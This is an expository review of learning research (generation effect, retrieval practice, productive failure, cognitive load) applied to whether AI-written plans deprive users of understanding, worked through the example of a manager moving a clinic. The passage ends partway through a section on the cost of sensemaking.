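# Desirable difficulty and AI assistants: does an instantly generated plan cost users the understanding that planning gives?

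## Plans, planning and the idea of a desirable difficulty

A desirable difficulty is a condition that makes practice harder or slower but improves later memory or transfer (applying what one has learned to new situations). The psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term in 1994. Spacing is a standard example. A student who spreads study sessions over several weeks makes slower visible progress than one who crams, but remembers more in the long run. The idea comes from research on teaching and training, and researchers now also apply it to AI assistants because an assistant can produce an essay, a program or a project plan in seconds, and people may have learned from some of the work it removes.

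Planning is a good case because people often find out what a task involves by planning it. For example, a manager has to move a medical clinic to a new building. She describes the move to an assistant in a few sentences and asks for a plan. Within seconds she has twelve steps, from giving notice on the old lease to reopening, each with a date. They look sensible. She changes two of the dates, sends the list to her staff and starts work. Two weeks later, the vaccine refrigerator supplier tells her it cannot deliver for another month. Delivery was step five, so the order of the steps no longer works.

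To repair the plan, she needs to know several things that a list of steps does not contain. She needs to know whether the goal is to reopen the clinic by a fixed date or, above all, to keep vaccinating throughout. She also needs the assumptions behind the dates and the options that a planner would have considered and rejected, such as renting a refrigerator or keeping the old building for an extra month. Finally, she needs to know which steps really have to wait for which others. A numbered list of twelve steps puts all 66 possible pairs of steps in some order, though only a few of those pairs reflect a real constraint. The vaccines cannot move until a cold refrigerator is waiting for them, while the phone lines could switch over in almost any week, but the list does not show this difference. Someone who worked out the order herself had to think about at least some of those pairs, whereas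 someone who received the plan has to reconstruct the reasons with the movers due on Monday.

A plan is the document listing the steps, while planning is the work of deciding what the steps should be. Soldiers have long made this distinction. The Eisenhower Library records President Eisenhower's remark of November 1957 that "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything", which he said he had heard long ago in the Army. The US Marine Corps manual *Planning* gives more of the reasoning. It describes planning as a learning process that prepares people mentally and improves their understanding of a situation. According to the manual, few plans run exactly as envisioned, but the process should still leave people more aware of their situation and so able to make better decisions later. A further chapter describes planning as giving people a point of departure from which to adapt.

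This doctrine is not evidence that planning has the effect. It also comes from a setting where the people who had to act on a plan, or their staff, had made it. The manager, by contrast, has the plan but has done very little of the planning.

The assistant's plan may well be better than the one the manager would have written, with a permit in it that she would have forgotten. But either the plan or her understanding can be good while the other is poor, so a careful test has to measure both. She can see only the plan, and finished-looking output (text, code or a plan polished enough to suggest that it needs no more thought) gives her little reason to ask what is missing. *Waypoint* (2026), a study of software developers who work with coding agents (AI systems that write and change code on their own), reports that polished plans can hide uncertainty about their premises. *Your plan may succeed,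 but what about failure?* (2025) studied people who used ChatGPT to plan long-term life goals. ChatGPT helped them break the goals into steps, but it kept confirming the goals and stressing good outcomes, which sometimes obscured signs of possible failure. A clinic plan in that style would not cover what to do if a supplier drops out.

The manager can report the problem to the assistant and get twelve new steps, and often she should. But she needs some understanding of the move to tell it the facts that matter, such as that the landlord will extend the old lease by only a week, and to judge whether the new list is better than the old one. How much understanding she needs, and whether it is worth an hour of her time to acquire it beforehand, are harder questions than the Army saying implies.

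### Bjork's idea and its condition

In *Memory and Metamemory Considerations in the Training of Human Beings*, Bjork (1994) argued that methods that speed up learning during training can fail to support performance afterwards, while methods that appear to make learning harder can improve it. Bjork also wrote the epilogue to *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994), a National Research Council report on human performance. There Bjork recommended introducing desirable difficulties into training and warned against "crutches that prop up performance artificially", such as drilling one subtask repeatedly or keeping practice conditions constant. Trainees do well with these crutches and come away with false confidence. Bjork also criticised programmes that give trainees solutions and answers they could have generated themselves, which is close to what the manager got.

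The recommendation rests on a distinction between learning and performance. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define learning as relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support long-term retention and transfer, and performance as the temporary fluctuations measurable during practice or immediately after it. For work with an assistant, the distinction separates what a person can do later and unaided from how well she does with help. Schmidt and Bjork (1992) had already given a working test. Before agreeing that one condition of practice has produced more learning than another, researchers usually require the difference to last over time or to survive the removal of the condition. If the manager runs the move smoothly with the assistant open, that is performance, and it is weak evidence of what she would know without the assistant.

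Bjork warns in his encyclopedia entry, *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* (2016), that many, perhaps most, of the difficulties one can create for learners are not desirable. A difficulty is desirable only if responding to it triggers mental processing that supports learning, and only if the learner has the knowledge and cues to respond successfully. The same task can therefore be desirable for one person and useless for another. A manager who has already moved two clinics can work out for herself what has to happen before the vaccines leave the old building. A manager who started last month and has never heard of the inspection that a new site needs will not include that step in her plan, however long she spends on it.

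Bjork and Bjork (2020), in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, soften this condition slightly. They write that a learner should succeed at producing the answer, or at least at recalling relevant knowledge, which may then make later study more effective. So the newcomer might list the seven steps she can think of, miss the inspection, and still learn more from the assistant's twelve than if she had read them without trying first. Whether people do learn more this way needs to be tested.

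Training and work also have different purposes. A trainee practises to be good at something later, so poor performance today can be acceptable, whereas the manager wants the clinic moved. In *Unwanted Ease*, an essay that connects desirable difficulties with AI help, Kaminske asks whether the point of homework is to get good grades or to practise and learn, and then asks the same of tasks in general. At work, the point is usually a mix of getting a result and learning. The added effort is worthwhile only if the manager can use the understanding it brings, either in this move when the supplier fails or in the next one.

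### Producing, recalling and handing over

People remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it, which is called the generation effect. In *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, Bjork and Bjork (2011) extend the term to solutions and procedures. They argue that people miss a chance to learn when they look up, or are shown, something they could have generated themselves. This again assumes that they have enough prior knowledge to generate it.

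Retrieval practice is recalling material from memory as a way of learning it. In this view, a test changes memory as well as measuring it, and trying to recall material can improve long-term memory more than reading it again, even when nobody corrects the answer. A failed attempt also shows people what they do not know. The manager practises retrieval if she closes the plan and explains to her head nurse, from memory, why the refrigerators come before the vaccines.

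Both terms come from the study of memory, and planning a move takes more than memory. The wider term is sensemaking, which means building a workable understanding of a situation in order to act in it. Guan and Rieh (2026), in *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work*, arrive at roughly this definition by taking what several rival models have in common. They argue that a ready-made AI synthesis reduces sensemaking to judging whether the output is plausible. Their example is a literature review, but the argument also applies to planning. The manager read twelve steps and asked herself whether they looked right, which is a much smaller job than working out what the steps should be.

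Cognitive offloading is using a tool or another person to reduce one's own mental work. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) gives everyday examples such as tilting the head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. There is nothing wrong with either. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, limit their concern to offloading that displaces formative work, as when people delegate ideas or judgment before they have a position of their own. A reminder about the inspection date saves the manager from having to remember it, but asking the assistant what has to happen before the inspection may take away her chance to understand the schedule.

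Overreliance, by contrast, is accepting AI output that is wrong or unsuitable. It is often discussed alongside lost understanding, and the two are easy to confuse. But the manager could accept a sound plan, which would not be overreliance, and still not know what to do when the refrigerators fail to arrive.

Friction is effort, delay or limits that designers deliberately add to the use of an assistant. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, reviewed 73 designs from 24 papers and sorted most of them by how they change the exchange. Some have the user contribute more, some restrict access to the output, and some change its amount or form. A forcing question, which the user must answer before going on, is an example of the first type. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested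 one kind that prompts people to examine the assumptions behind an AI-written plan. A scaffold is interface support that leads the user through part of the thinking, such as stating goals before a draft appears.

### Which effort is worth asking for

These terms make it possible to put the question precisely. Which effort in drafting builds understanding, and which only wastes time?

Researchers generally agree that some friction wastes time. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) is sympathetic to friction but cautions that not all of it is productive. Chen and Gero give examples from their own design work. To slow people's reading, they tried randomly alternating capital and small letters in the chatbot's answers and making the text shake. Both made reading harder, but they dropped them because the effort went into deciphering the text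 and the answers became hard to use. Their criterion was that friction should turn the user's attention toward the task, the user's own reasoning or the content of the answer. Fixed delays have a related weakness. Su and colleagues point out that a delay does not ensure that anyone thinks during it, and that it holds up people who have already done their thinking.

Learning research offers a similar criterion. Bjork's encyclopedia entry suggests that desirable difficulties tend to exercise the same kinds of processing that people will need later. Bjork and Bjork also discuss a proposal from research on motor skills for identifying good difficulties in advance. A difficulty should be relevant to the task, require something the learner is not already doing, and be one the learner has a chance of solving. In the clinic example, retyping the twelve steps into a spreadsheet takes effort, but the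 manager will never need to do it in a crisis. She will need to decide which steps could go ahead without the refrigerators when the supplier calls, so practising that decision looks like a much better use of ten minutes. This is only a prediction, though, and researchers need a way to test whether she understands more afterwards.

### Four measures of understanding

Studies use at least four, and they do not all pick up the same thing.

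The simplest measure is recall, or what people remember of the material once it is out of sight. Chen and Gero measured recall and recognition in a study of short writing tasks with a chatbot. Recall is easy to score, but it can overstate or understate understanding. The manager might recite all twelve steps without knowing why they come in that order, or forget the wording but still be able to rebuild the schedule from its constraints.

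Another approach is to have people judge errors. Su and colleagues had participants write an essay from four source summaries, then gave them eight AI-written passages based on the same sources. Half of the passages either misreported the evidence or drew conclusions it did not support. Participants worked without AI but could consult the sources, so the task measured judgment more than memory. Experiments on overreliance are similar, since they test whether people accept a faulty plan.

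Researchers can also change the circumstances and ask people to revise the plan. This test is closest to the manager's situation, because a sensible revision draws on goals, dependencies and rejected options together. It is hard to score, however, because there may be several good revisions.

Finally, researchers can set a new task and take the assistant away. Kaminske describes an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people solved twelve fraction problems with an AI assistant available and then, without warning, had to do three more on their own. An unaided test like this comes closest to the standard that Schmidt and Bjork set. However, it measures general skill, and a manager could become good at planning moves but still know too little about this particular move.

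The timing of a test matters as much as the choice of measure. By Soderstrom and Bjork's definitions, a test given minutes after the work may still be measuring performance rather than learning, and the manager's trouble only appeared two weeks later. A recall test at the end of an hour's session and an unaided task the following month could produce opposite results for the same assistant, and both results could be correct.

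Many studies also ask people how much they feel they understood or how hard they thought. These answers are useful, but they cannot replace a test. The National Research Council epilogue harshly criticized the "smile sheets" on which trainees rate their courses, because an easy course can leave people pleased and overconfident. Bjork and Bjork explain that rereading a chapter makes it feel familiar, which readers mistake for comprehension. By the time the supplier calls, the manager may have read her twelve steps a dozen times and feel that she knows them well.

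## Experiments without AI on producing, recalling and planning

Psychologists were comparing people who produce material with people who receive it long before anyone could ask an AI assistant for a plan. Their experiments mostly use words, short texts and classroom problems, which are very different from a task like moving a clinic. But the experimenters could give both groups exactly the same material in the end, so any reliable difference in what people remember comes from how they got the material. This is hard to do when one person writes a plan and another gets one from an assistant.

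### Producing a word instead of reading it

Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, looked for hard evidence for the common belief that people learn better by doing. Some earlier experiments had let participants come up with any word they liked, which makes the comparison with reading unfair because people may pick words they find easy to remember. Slamecka and Graf therefore used a task in which nearly everyone produced the same word. They told a participant a rule, such as "synonym", and gave them a card with a cue word and the first letter of the answer. Given "rapid" and the letter f, almost everybody says "fast". Participants in the reading condition got a card with both words. Everyone said both words aloud.

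In the first experiment, 24 students went through 100 cards and then picked the second word of each pair from a set of three. Those who had produced the words recognised more of them than those who had read them, and were more confident about the ones they got right. The effect appeared again in four further experiments, including versions where the same people did both tasks, where nobody warned them about a test, and where they had to recall the words instead of recognising them. In the last experiment, students recalled 68% of the words they had produced and 61% of those they had read, averaged over five rounds.

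Almost every attempt to produce a word succeeded, with a median error rate of 6% in the first experiment. Slamecka and Graf left the failed words out of the scoring, so these experiments cannot show what happens when someone tries and gets it wrong. The third experiment also tested memory for the cue words. Participants had to attend to a cue to find its rhyme, yet they recognised the cues no better than the readers did, although the results were less clear when Slamecka and Graf tested recall instead of recognition. If the benefit is similarly limited in other tasks, a manager who works out one step of the clinic move will remember that step better, but not necessarily the steps around it.

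### How much difference it makes

Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues (2007), in *The generation effect*, combined 445 results from 86 studies in a meta-analysis, which is a statistical summary of many experiments. The average effect size was 0.40. An effect size of this kind, usually written *d*, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

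*d* = (average after producing − average after reading) / standard deviation

If readers remember 20 words on average, with a standard deviation of 5, an effect size of 0.40 means that producers remember 22 on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average producer remembers more than about 66% of readers. A randomly chosen producer beats a randomly chosen reader only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. An effect of this size is easy to miss in any one person, though it shows up reliably in a large group.

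McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2020) reviewed 310 experiments in *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*. People remembered 58% of what they had produced and 48% of what they had read. For memory of the items themselves, the gap was 14 percentage points when the same people did both tasks, but 7 points when different people did each, possibly because people who do both give extra attention to the items they have to produce and neglect the others. The 7-point figure is the better guide for the clinic, since the manager either makes her plan or receives it. Producing the material helped only when it was meaningful; people remembered 44% of nonsense words either way.

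Planning gives people far more freedom than a card with a first letter on it, and McCurdy and colleagues have some evidence on whether such freedom affects memory. They sorted tasks by how tightly the instructions constrained the answer. A loose task gave only a cue word, a medium one added a rule such as "think of the opposite", and a tight one also added part of the answer. People later remembered 64% of what they had produced in loose tasks, 59% in medium ones and 53% in tight ones. The difference appeared when people had to recall the words, but not reliably when they only had to recognise them. It was largest when they recalled them without cues (48%, 35% and 30%).

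This comparison gives only limited support to the idea that free drafting would help even more. It compares words produced in looser tasks with words produced in more constrained ones, often from different experiments, without subtracting what readers in those experiments remembered. If the looser tasks happened to use shorter lists, both producers and readers would remember more. The same article also reports results by type of task, including readers' scores, which allows a rough check. Tasks that gave only a cue had a 15-point advantage over reading, compared with 10 points for tasks that supplied the beginning of the word. This fits the claim that freedom helps, but the largest advantage, 21 points, came from arithmetic, where people have no freedom in what they produce.

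Slamecka and Graf designed their cards to prevent people from choosing whatever they would remember. That freedom complicates memory research, but it may be part of the benefit of planning, because a manager who arranges a move in her own way will probably choose an arrangement that makes sense to her.

McCurdy and colleagues also examined experiments that compared easy and hard versions of a producing task, such as simple and difficult anagrams. If the benefit came from effort, it should have been larger for the hard version. The advantage over reading was 18 points for the easy tasks and 17 for the hard ones. Relatively few experiments included this comparison, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed, but these results don't suggest that making people work harder at producing something helps them remember it.

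### A font that was hard to read

In 2018 a team at RMIT University in Melbourne released Sans Forgetica, a typeface with back-slanted letters that have gaps in them. The team deliberately made it hard to read, based on the idea of desirable difficulty, and presented it as a way for students to remember more of what they read. It got a lot of publicity.

Independent tests did not confirm this. Taylor, Sanson and colleagues (2020) ran experiments with 882 people and found no evidence that the font helped memory. On a task with word pairs, people remembered fewer of the words printed in the font. Cushing and Bodner (2022) tried the font for proofreading, where slower reading might seem useful, and found that it made people worse at spotting errors.

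*Sans Forgetica Is Not Desirable for Learning* (Geller, Davis and Peterson, 2020) offers the most informative comparison. People studied word pairs in which some words had letters missing, as in "G_RL", and others were complete but printed in a font with gaps in its letters. The missing letters improved later recall, but the font did not. Both kinds of gap slow reading, but only missing letters make readers supply part of the word from their own knowledge. Chen and Gero's shaking text also made reading harder without making readers supply anything, as would an assistant that printed the clinic plan in pale grey.

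### Rebuilding a whole text

Word lists have no argument and no order that matters, so whole texts resemble a plan more closely. *Text Generation Benefits Learning* (Schindler and Richter, 2023) combined 129 results from 20 studies with 3,551 participants. In these studies, one group read a text while another had to rebuild it by filling in missing letters or words, or by putting scrambled sentences back in order. Rebuilding the text improved learning, with an average effect size of 0.41, almost the same as for words. Extra time does not seem to explain the benefit, because the effect was about as large in studies that limited everyone's time (0.45) as in studies that did not (0.37).

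The results behind this average vary a good deal, though. Schindler and Richter cite half a dozen papers in which the benefit did not appear consistently. Studies up to 2000 had an average effect of 0.63, and later ones only 0.28. One standard correction for missing negative results also lowers the overall average to 0.28, although another check found no sign that such results were missing. An effect near 0.3 is probably a safer estimate than 0.41.

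Text length may also matter. For texts of more than 900 words, the average effect was close to zero (0.05). However, only 12 of the 129 results came from texts that long, and length made no clear difference once Schindler and Richter accounted for other features of the studies. An assistant's plan can easily exceed 900 words when it includes explanations, and there is very little evidence about texts of that length.

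The effect also depended on the task and the kind of text. With explanatory texts, putting sentences back in order had an effect of 0.77, and filling in missing letters had an effect of 0.23. With stories, filling in letters had the larger effect (0.57, against 0.36 for ordering sentences), though that difference could be chance. Schindler and Richter's explanation is that readers of a story connect the events unprompted, so they gain most from a task that makes them look closely at the details. Readers of an explanatory text tend to focus on separate facts, so they gain from having to work out how the facts fit together.

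A numbered plan is more like an explanatory text in this respect, since it lists separate instructions and leaves out most of the connections between them. If the theory is right, the manager would learn more from sorting her twelve steps into order than from filling in blanks in a finished list. That idea is useful for designing scaffolds, but there is little evidence for it. The figure of 0.77 comes from 11 results. Eight others, from tasks where people unscrambled the letters of a word or the words of a sentence, averaged 0.85 with explanatory texts, and it is not obvious why that would follow from the theory. The scrambled texts also had one correct order, whereas the steps of a clinic move can be done in many workable orders and the manager has to choose among them.

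### Recalling what one has read

Once the manager has seen the assistant's plan, she can no longer produce it herself, but she can still put it away and try to recall it. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, tested how much this kind of recall helps learning.

In the first experiment, 120 students read two passages of about 260 words, one on the sun and one on sea otters, for seven minutes each. They then spent seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down everything they could remember of the other, on a sheet that showed only its title. Nobody told them what they had missed. The final test came five minutes, two days or a week later, and the score was the share of each passage's 30 ideas that a student could write down. In a second experiment, 180 students spent four periods on a single passage, with different mixtures of reading and recalling.

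| What students did | Recall after 5 minutes | After 2 days | After 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: read, then reread | 81% | 54% | 42% |
| Experiment 1: read, then recalled | 75% | 68% | 56% |
| Experiment 2: read in all four periods | 83% | not tested | 40% |
| Experiment 2: read in three, recalled in one | 78% | not tested | 56% |
| Experiment 2: read in one, recalled in three | 71% | not tested | 61% |

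In both experiments, students who reread remembered more after five minutes, but within two days those who had practised recall remembered more. A researcher who tested only at the end of the session would therefore have wrongly recommended rereading. In the first experiment, students who had practised recall remembered as much after a week as those who had reread did after two days.

Before the students in the second experiment left, Roediger and Karpicke asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they would remember the passage in a week. Those who had only read the passage, about 14 times, gave the highest ratings, 4.8 on average. Those who had read it between three and four times and recalled it three times gave an average of 4.0. A week later, the group that had only read the passage remembered the least of it.

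The largest gap in the second experiment is hard to interpret because recall periods lasted ten minutes and reading periods only five, so the students who recalled three times also spent longer on the passage. In the first experiment the times were equal, and the students who recalled the passage scored 14 points higher after a week.

*The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention* (Rowland, 2014) is a meta-analysis that included only studies that gave testing and rereading equal time. This comparison is strict because people who reread see all of the material again, while those who try to recall it get back only what they remember, unless someone corrects them. Rowland also left out classroom studies, because what students do is harder to control in a classroom than in a laboratory. Testing still improved retention more than rereading did, and recalling material helped more than recognising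 it. For the manager, that favours writing out the steps from memory over taking a quiz in which she ticks the right one.

### Does recall still help when the material is complicated?

A student can learn many facts about sea otters one at a time, but has to understand the steps of a plan together, because the reason for one step often lies in another. The main articles in a 2015 special issue of *Educational Psychology Review* concluded that recall practice does not help with this kind of material. If that were right, the case for making the manager recall her plan would be very weak.

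Rawson (2015), in *The Status of the Testing Effect for Complex Materials*, disputed the conclusion in the same issue. Rawson first addresses sample sizes. In one set of experiments, van Gog and colleagues had students learn to solve problems such as finding the fault in an electrical circuit. Some students studied worked examples, with the solutions written out, and others alternated between studying examples and practising. The average effect of practice was 0.19 and was not statistically significant. Leahy and colleagues taught children to read bus timetables and found an effect of 0.20 after a week, also not significant.

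Rawson calculated the power of these tests, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real. Power was 43% for the combined experiments of van Gog and colleagues and 8% for Leahy and colleagues' experiment. The latter would miss a real effect of that size more than nine times out of ten, so it cannot show that the effect is absent. Rawson thinks the benefit of practice was small in these experiments but consistently in the expected direction.

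This seems right about the bus timetables, but another of Rawson's arguments is less convincing. Rawson thinks van Gog and colleagues could have justified a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction and would have made their combined result significant. But van Gog and Kester had found a sizeable effect in the opposite direction (−0.66) in an earlier experiment on circuits, so there seems to have been little reason to rule that possibility out.

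Testing the argument that complexity itself is the cause also requires experiments that vary complexity, and the ones with worked examples did not. De Jonge and colleagues came closer by having students learn a text of about a thousand words on black holes, in its proper order in one experiment and with the sentences scrambled in another. Recall practice had an effect of 0.13 with the coherent text and 0.58 with the scrambled one. This fits the idea that recalling helps people most when it gives them a reason to organise material that arrives in pieces. But the students practised by filling gaps in single sentences, which may be a poor way to learn how the parts of a whole text connect.

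Broader evidence on texts is more favourable. Rawson gives Rowland's averages as 0.58 for prose, 0.59 for word pairs and 0.39 for word lists. The prose average rose to 0.73 in studies where people either got corrections or recalled at least three quarters of the material during practice. So recall practice very probably helps people remember connected text, and more so if they can check what they recalled afterwards. The manager could easily check, since the plan is still on her screen.

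The evidence on solving problems is thin and contradictory. Rawson also describes an experiment by Darabi and colleagues in which engineering students worked with a simulated plant for distilling alcohol and water. After some basic instruction, one group studied four worked examples of how to diagnose and repair a malfunction, while another had to deal with four malfunctions themselves. Several days later, the students who had made the repairs did much better (0.98) on problems that differed from the ones they had practised. This experiment and van Gog and Kester's experiment with circuits both involved finding faults and had tests days later, but they found large effects in opposite directions, so it would be unwise to base a general rule on either.

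### Trying before being shown

In most of the experiments so far, people either produced a correct answer or had already seen it. By contrast, a manager who drafts her own plan before asking the assistant will get some of it wrong and then see a better version.

In classroom studies of productive failure, students first try to solve a problem that requires a concept nobody has taught them. They usually fail, and then the teacher explains the concept. The comparison group gets the same explanation first and works on problems afterwards. Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies and found an average effect size of 0.36 in favour of trying first. The effect rose to as much as 0.58 when lessons closely followed the principles of productive failure, for instance by using problems that allow several approaches and building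 the explanation on the students' own attempts.

This is encouraging for a manager who drafts first, because everyone in these studies eventually received the full explanation, so the gain came from the order alone. However, the results favoured explaining first for children in roughly the second to fifth grades, and for general skills that do not belong to a particular subject. Sinha and Kapur's correction for publication bias raised the estimate to 0.87. Such corrections usually lower estimates, so that figure is somewhat suspect.

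Their studies also had a teacher who knew which mistakes to expect and could explain why each one fails. An assistant that just prints twelve correct steps after the manager's seven would leave her to compare the lists and work out why the inspection is on only one of them.

Looking something up online is closer to what people do with an assistant. In *Answer First or Google First?*, Giebl, Mena and colleagues (2021) gave people programming problems. Some could search the internet immediately, while others had to attempt a solution first. Trying first improved later memory, but it seemed to help mainly those who already knew something about programming. Bjork attached the same condition, prior knowledge, to desirable difficulties. Researchers have since run the same comparison with AI help in place of a search engine.

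### Making the plan oneself

Few experiments compare people who make a plan with people who receive one. Writing researchers have studied part of the question, because an outline is a plan for a text. Kellogg (1988), in *Attentional Overload and Writing Performance*, had college students write letters, some after preparing an outline and some without one. The outlines led to better letters. Starting with a rough draft instead of trying to write a polished one did not. Kellogg argues that writers who have already decided what to say, and in what order, can give their full attention to putting it into sentences.

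In a second experiment, some students outlined only in their heads, and their letters were as good as those of students who wrote the outline down. This fits the distinction between a plan and planning, since the benefit did not depend on having the document. But Kellogg compared outlining with not outlining and gave no group a good outline written by someone else, so these two experiments do not show whether a supplied outline would have improved the letters just as much. Judges rated the letters, but nobody tested what the writers understood about their subject a week later.

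Health psychologists have directly compared plans people make themselves with plans they are given, though the plans were much shorter. An if-then plan, or implementation intention, links a situation to a response, such as "If someone offers me a third drink, then I will ask for water." People who make such plans are more likely to do what they intended than people who only have the intention. In a randomised trial with 248 people from the general population (Armitage, 2009), some participants wrote their own if-then plan for drinking less alcohol, others received one from the experimenter, and control groups had no such plan. Those with a plan cut down their drinking, and the supplied plans worked about as well as the self-written ones.

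This is one exploratory trial, but it counts against the view that people always need to produce a plan themselves to benefit from it. Someone who reads "ask for water" understands the whole plan at once, and there are no other steps it could disrupt. She needs to think of it at the right moment, and she can do that with a sentence someone else wrote.

Parts of the clinic plan are like this. The assistant could have added, "If the refrigerators are late, then rent one and keep the old building's supply running." The manager could have used that line without thinking of it herself, and it might have helped her more than an hour of drafting. But supplied contingencies work only for problems that somebody foresaw. When the landlord will extend the old lease by only a week, she has to work out how that affects the other steps, and Armitage's participants never had to do anything comparable.

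### What the tests measured

Most of this research measured memory for content. McCurdy and colleagues included only studies that had people recognise or recall items. Of Schindler and Richter's 129 results, 123 came from scoring what a text stated outright. The other six came from scoring inferences or themes spanning several sentences, which is much closer to understanding. The average effect across those six was 0.21, with a margin of error from −0.14 to 0.57, so the true effect could be zero, or it could be larger than the effect on memory.

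Most delays were also short. Nine of the 129 results came from tests between one day and two weeks later. McCurdy and colleagues analysed 804 comparisons, 40 of which involved a delay of more than a day. In those 40, producing beat reading by 16 points, compared with 10 on immediate tests, which suggests that short experiments may understate the benefit. Schindler and Richter did not find that the advantage grew with delay for whole texts.

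Research on productive failure is more relevant, since it often tests whether students understand a concept and can apply it to new problems. But the students were learning mathematics or science, where the explanation they receive stays true, while a plan can become wrong after a call from a supplier. None of the experiments described here gave people a plan, changed the circumstances and asked them to revise it. The distillation plant experiment comes closest, because students had to diagnose and fix faults in a system with many connected parts, but it is only one experiment and it concerns a machine.

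## What the theory predicts for AI-written plans, and where the comparison breaks

The experiments on words, texts and classroom problems did not test plans like the clinic manager's, so any forecast about her depends on a theory of why producing and recalling material helps. Effort alone can't explain the benefit, because the hard-to-read font added effort without helping. A useful theory has to predict which kinds of extra work help, whom they help, and on which later tests.

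### Matching the work to the later test

In *A contextual framework for understanding when difficulties are desirable*, McDaniel and Butler (2011) propose that the outcome of adding a difficulty depends jointly on the material, the difficulty, the learner and the later test. As Schindler and Richter explain the framework, a difficulty improves learning only if it triggers thinking that the later test requires and that neither the material nor the learner's habits would have triggered anyway.

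For example, explanatory texts already lead readers to focus on individual facts, so filling in missing letters mostly repeats what reading does, while putting scrambled sentences in order adds to it. This fits the larger benefit Schindler and Richter found for ordering sentences in such texts.

But that finding does not independently confirm the framework, because McDaniel and colleagues developed it alongside their own experiments in the 1980s, and Schindler and Richter's averages include those experiments. The framework does suggest one reason later studies found smaller benefits. Up to 2000, 33 of 49 results came from the pairings it recommends (ordering sentences in explanatory texts and filling in letters in stories), compared with only 16 of the 80 later results. The decline still remained after Schindler and Richter took the pairings into account, so badly matched tasks cannot fully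 explain it. They describe the support for the framework as partial.

Schindler and Richter could not test the part about learners, because too few studies reported what people already knew or how often they rebuilt the text correctly. The part about the later test has some indirect support. Rebuilding a text helped more than twice as much on tests where people wrote down everything they remembered as on tests where they answered prompts. Most of the results with prompts came from filling in missing letters, which may be poor preparation for some of the questions. Schindler and Richter also consider a different explanation, that people without prompts depend more on how well they have organised the material in memory.

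Applying the framework to the clinic has to start with the later test, the supplier's phone call. If the refrigerators come a month late, the manager will have to decide what else must move, so she needs to know how the steps depend on one another. Because a numbered list already draws her attention to each step separately, the extra work should make her think about the connections between them.

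| Extra work on the plan | What it makes her think about | Expected help when the supplier is late |
|---|---|---|
| Retyping the steps into a spreadsheet | The wording | Almost none |
| Filling in words missing from the steps | Each step on its own | Little |
| Putting shuffled steps in order | What usually comes before what | Some |
| Marking which steps must wait for which, and why | The real constraints | Most |

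Sorting ranks below marking in this table because she could sort the steps correctly from a general sense of how moves go, without learning which constraints are real. The ranking depends on the circumstances. If the assistant had already drawn the dependencies as arrows, copying them would teach her almost nothing. If she only had to list the steps for the clinic's board next week, filling in missing words might be reasonable practice.

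This flexibility is also a weakness of the framework. When an exercise fails to help, a defender can always suggest that people were already doing that kind of thinking. To test the framework, researchers have to say beforehand what thinking the plan triggers, what thinking the exercise adds and what the later test requires.

An older theory by Bjork and Bjork suggests that timing matters too. In their theory, every item in memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how well a person has learned the item, meaning how many connections it has to other things she knows. Retrieval strength is how easily the item comes to mind at the moment. The more easily it comes to mind, the less storage strength she gains by studying or recalling it again, so a little forgetting makes the next attempt more useful. The manager should therefore gain less from explaining the plan to her head nurse a minute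 after reading it than from explaining it the next morning, as long as she can still remember most of it.

### Why a newcomer may learn more from a finished plan

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller began to develop in the 1980s, leads to different advice. Its starting point is that people can hold only a few new items in mind at once. Searching for a solution to an unfamiliar problem uses much of this capacity. A new manager thinks of a step, checks whether it brings the reopening closer, notices that it clashes with the lease and tries another. She may end up with a usable schedule but have had little attention left to notice general patterns, such as that inspections have to come before anything that needs a licence.

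The burden grows with the number of things a person has to consider together, and that number is high when the steps of a plan depend on one another.

A worked example sets out a solution step by step, so the student doesn't have to search for one. In a 1985 algebra study by Sweller and Graham Cooper, students who had studied worked examples solved later problems faster and with fewer errors than students who had practised solving similar problems. The advantage held only when the later problems had the same structure as the examples, which is a serious limit for a manager whose problem changes when the supplier calls.

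An assistant's plan also differs somewhat from a worked example, such as an algebra problem that shows a student how each line leads to the next. A list of twelve dated steps is closer to the answer at the back of the book, because it doesn't explain why one step depends on another. On this theory, a newcomer should learn more from a plan that gives the reason for each dependency. The assistant could also give most of the reasons and leave two or three for her to work out, as teachers do with partly completed examples.

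The advantage of worked examples shrinks as people learn more and can reverse, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect. A manager who has already moved two clinics has her own way of organising a move, so when she reads someone else's explanation, she has to check it against what she already knows.

In cognitive load theory, as in Bjork and Bjork's work, the right amount of difficulty depends on prior learning. But cognitive load theory and research on productive failure differ over a newcomer who drafts a plan, misses the inspection and then sees a better plan. Cognitive load theory suggests that she mostly wasted her time and should have studied the good plan first, while research on productive failure suggests that the attempt prepares her to notice the inspection and wonder why she left it out. Which is right for planning probably depends a lot on whether the assistant then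 explains why the inspection belongs where it does.

### A ready-made representation saves work

So far this section has covered what people learn from material that stays the same. Sensemaking research covers situations people have to work out as they go, and some of it supports using a ready-made plan.

Russell, Stefik and colleagues (1993), in *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking*, studied a team at Xerox that had to design a single training course from the documentation for 21 laser printers. The team needed a standard format for describing a printer. Their first version had no place for components or ways a printer could fail, so they changed it, and they changed it twice more as they discovered other things that did not fit. Russell and colleagues call such leftovers "residue" and argue that residue drives people to find a better representation. They break down the cost of making sense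 of something roughly as follows:

cost of sensemaking = finding a representation + finding the data + fitting the data into the representation

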